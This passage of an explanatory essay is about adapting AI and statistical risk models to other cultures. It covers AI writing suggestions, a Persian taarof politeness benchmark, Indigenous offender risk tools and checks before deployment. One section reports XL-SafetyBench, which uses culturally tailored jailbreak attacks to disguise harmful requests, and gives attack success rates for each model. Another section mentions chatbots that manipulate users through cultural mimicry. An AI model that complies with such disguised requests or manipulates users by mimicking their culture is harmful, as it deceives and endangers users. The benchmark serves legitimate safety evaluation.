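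Agarwal and colleagues measured the similarity between Indian and American texts on a scale from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. They also trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent when the writers had used suggestions, and from 82.9 to 60 per cent on the leave requests alone, which mention no food or festivals. The Indian writers' descriptions also lost detail. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with her family and lighting earthen lamps, while a text written with AI focused on gifts, gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

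Better grammar does not seem to explain the convergence between Indian and American writing, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries. A more plausible explanation is that everyone who uses the same assistant starts to sound alike, and texts did also become more similar within each country. To measure how far each group moved towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared people using AI with people in the other country writing without it. Indians moved towards Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans moved towards Indians' by 0.12.

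The shift towards American style is probably real, but it is small and accompanies a general loss of variety. It is also less certain than the significance tests suggest, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, a version of Galton's problem. The evidence that people's actual preferences changed is even weaker. Three Indian texts written with AI named sushi as a favourite food, compared with none written without it, while Christmas was about equally popular in both groups.

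The Indians also benefited from the tool, finishing 35 per cent faster with its suggestions, compared with 30 per cent faster for the Americans. Someone in a hurry may accept the drawback in order to write a leave request faster. The drawback is easier to see across a whole country than in any one email, so users are unlikely to complain.

### When "be my guest" means "please pay"

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time," but expect her to insist on paying. The offer is not meant literally. It is part of a ritual politeness that Iranians call *taarof*. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces 450 role-play scenes about taarof. In 70 per cent of them the right response uses taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee offers colleagues a special tea and refusing would seem rude.

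Five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, responded appropriately in only 34 to 42 per cent of the scenes that called for taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness, but in 76 to 93 per cent of those where directness was better. Three groups of 11 people also answered a sample of the scenes. In those that called for taarof, native Persian speakers were right 81.8 per cent of the time, people of Iranian heritage 60.0 per cent, and people with no Iranian background 42.3 per cent. The models scored closest to the group with no Iranian background. A standard politeness detector would have missed the problem, because it rated 84.5 per cent of one model's responses as polite, although only 41.7 per cent met Iranian expectations.

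Some correct responses had bad reasons behind them. GPT-4o declined to let a woman pay for dinner on the grounds that men customarily pay, whereas taarof calls for insisting on the bill regardless of who offers to pay. A test that marks only the final behaviour would count this as cultural knowledge.

Asking in Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Stating that a scene took place in Iran barely changed the larger models' scores, so the language was a much stronger cue than the name of the country.

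Gohari Sadr and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on pairs of good and bad responses to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. On 78 test scenes that called for taarof, the number of appropriate responses rose from 29 to 62, or 79.5 per cent. The model also did slightly better in the 27 scenes where taarof was wrong, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. Putting twelve worked examples in the prompt, without any training, brought the score to 57.6 per cent.

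These gains are impressive for a few hundred examples, but the test scenes cover the same 12 topics as the training scenes, and each is a single exchange. Real taarof goes back and forth several times, and knowing when to stop is part of the skill.

### Safety and cultural awareness in newer models

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, across ten countries, in their main languages. Half of the test consists of attacks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. The attacks draw on local conditions. For example, South Korean tenants often pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent, and a fraud based on that custom would not appear in a translated list of American crimes.

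The other half contains ordinary requests with a cultural mistake buried in them. Somebody might ask for help planning a thank-you visit in France and mention in passing that she will bring chrysanthemums, which the French associate with death. The model passes if it points out the problem. Two native speakers per country checked and selected the final items. These are the averages for six of the models:

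| Model | Attacks that succeeded (lower is better) | Cultural problems noticed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most cultural problems, but over two-fifths of the attacks on it succeeded. Grok 4.20 resisted attacks better but missed three-quarters of the cultural problems. Across all ten models, those that resisted attacks better tended to detect more problems (the correlation between the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of problems detected was −0.74). Among the seven models whose developers don't release the weights, the correlation was only −0.27 and not significant. With seven models, even a correlation of −0.7 would not have been significant, so this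 is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. Still, the results for Gemini and Grok show that a buyer can't infer one score from the other.

The most useful result for a modeller is that models often fail to notice cultural problems they know about. When Choi and colleagues asked about the problems in short, direct questions, the ten models recognised 83.2 per cent of them on average. When the same problems were minor details in a longer task, the models recognised 49.9 per cent. A quiz about customs will therefore make a model look much safer to deploy than it is. Results also varied widely between countries, from 69.5 per cent in the United States to 37.7 per cent in India. Each country appears in only one language, so the cause could be the language or the culture.

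Choosing a locally developed model did not solve the problem. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built for particular countries, and most detected fewer than 15 per cent of the cultural problems. Some of these models appeared to resist attacks well only because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent, which does not make them safe in any useful sense.

Every scenario in the cultural test contains a problem, so the test measures sensitivity but not specificity, and a model that warned everybody about everything would score 100 per cent. The taarof scenes are better designed in this respect, because a model that always assumed taarof applied would get nearly a third of them wrong. Developers have released stronger models since Choi and colleagues ran the test, so the scores may well have risen. The gap in scores between direct and buried questions is the result most likely to last, because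 it appeared in all ten models.

### Why some transfers work

Several Canadian tools have performed adequately when applied to Indigenous people. The Government of British Columbia found that the tool its probation officers use predicts reoffending well for Indigenous and non-Indigenous people alike. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023) reported that the scale the Correctional Service uses to help set a prisoner's first security level still has predictive validity for Indigenous men. In both cases, the organisation that uses the tool also evaluated it. Palo Alto University's *How may colonialism factor into Indigenous youth risk for violence?* describes a study that found a youth violence assessment tool adequate for Indigenous youth, though the researchers still wanted more culturally sensitive tools.

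The Quebec results suggest why. In the older tool, the criminal history section had almost the same AUC for both groups (0.70 and 0.71), and only one of its eight items worked noticeably differently between them. The section on companions predicted significantly less well for Indigenous men. A previous conviction is a recorded event that predicts further convictions in both groups, but whether a man has "few prosocial friends" depends on the assessor's idea of a good friend. In a small community where many people have criminal records, having friends with records is also weaker evidence about him.

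Taarof looks like the opposite case, because almost all of it depends on interpretation. Models could learn it because scholars had already described its rules, native speakers could check the examples, and the training included situations where the rules don't apply. A norm that nobody has written down would be much harder to teach. So a model is most likely to transfer to another culture when its inputs are plain facts with the same consequences in both places, or when local people can supply and correct what the model lacks.

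### When an accurate model does harm

Better data can reduce all of these errors, but it can't prevent harm that comes from how people use the model. Suppose a model correctly predicts that young men in the village almost never refuse a request that comes through their grandfathers. A health worker could use this to get more of them vaccinated. A lender could also use it to sell them bad loans, and a more accurate model would make that easier.

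Gohari Sadr and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own method. A chatbot that has mastered taarof could win an Iranian's trust and then exploit it, which they call manipulation "through cultural mimicry". They also warn against systems that guess a user's background and adapt without asking. They propose letting users control the adaptation, which protects people when a system adapts clumsily but offers little protection if it is designed to deceive them.

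Accurate profiles can also be used to sort people. By Lee and colleagues' figures, correcting Static-99R for Indigenous men would nearly double the estimated risk of a man with a score of 2, because of his ancestry. The prediction would be more accurate, at least over five years, but he might spend longer in a stricter prison because of it. The Yellowhead Institute (2018), a First Nations-led research centre, argues that such labels compound, since each stricter placement further reduces a prisoner's liberty. If stricter placements also make it harder to get into programmes or win release, the label helps to produce the outcome it predicts.

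Whether to make that correction depends largely on what a high score leads to, and statistics can't settle it. If a high score brings extra treatment and support, underestimating a man's risk deprives him of help. But if it brings a higher security level, correcting the underestimate punishes him for conditions he didn't choose.

### Checks before deployment

Before applying a model to a new population, a modeller should collect local cases with known outcomes. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80 per cent to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 people who had the outcome, which means following about 600 people if the base rate is 10 per cent. One of the five samples that Lee and colleagues combined had only four reoffenders among its 35 Indigenous men. The confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.27 to 0.97, so that sample alone could not show whether the tool was excellent or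 worse than chance.

Where there is no recorded outcome to check a model's output against, local people should judge it on the kind of task that users will bring. Perfect agreement is unrealistic, since native Persian speakers matched the expected response in about four out of five taarof scenes. It is also necessary to check whether the people who fill in the inputs do so consistently. In British Columbia, some probation officers marked a problem as present only if they thought it had contributed to the crime, while others marked it whenever they saw it.

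She should then report error rates separately for each group. If 900 of the lender's 1,000 customers live in the home village and 100 in the next valley, a specificity of 90 per cent in the village and 75 per cent in the valley averages 88.5 per cent, which looks fine. Even equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places but the default rate in the valley is half that in the village, 47 per cent of flagged customers default in the village and 30 per cent in the valley. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters for the decision, preferably with the people affected.

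If the model ranks people correctly but its percentages are off, recalibration may be enough. When the base rate drops from 10 to 5 per cent, the odds of default fall from one defaulter for every 9 men who repay to one for every 19, so the correction is to multiply each man's odds by 9/19. An estimated risk of 30 per cent becomes about 17 per cent. This assumes that the inputs work the same way in both places. If they don't, as with age in Static-99R, the weights have to be fitted again.

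People also need a way to appeal that lets them question the model as well as the facts it used. Under the dissenting judges' reading of the law, Ewert could have used it to correct a wrongly recorded score, but not to object that the score meant nothing for a Métis man. The majority noted that the prison grievance system had not worked for him, and the judgment came 18 years after the service first became aware of the concern. An appeal should go to a person who can set the model's result aside. The organisation should also count successful appeals by group, because a cluster in one group may be the first sign that a transfer has failed.

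She should not deploy the model if there are too few local cases to measure its errors, if it does worse than the people or simple rules it would replace, or if the people affected by its mistakes have no way to contest them. She also should not deploy it if its main purpose would be objectionable even with a perfect model, as with the lender who uses a grandfather's authority. If she is unsure whether to deploy it, she can run it alongside the existing process for a year without acting on its output, and compare its predictions with what happens.
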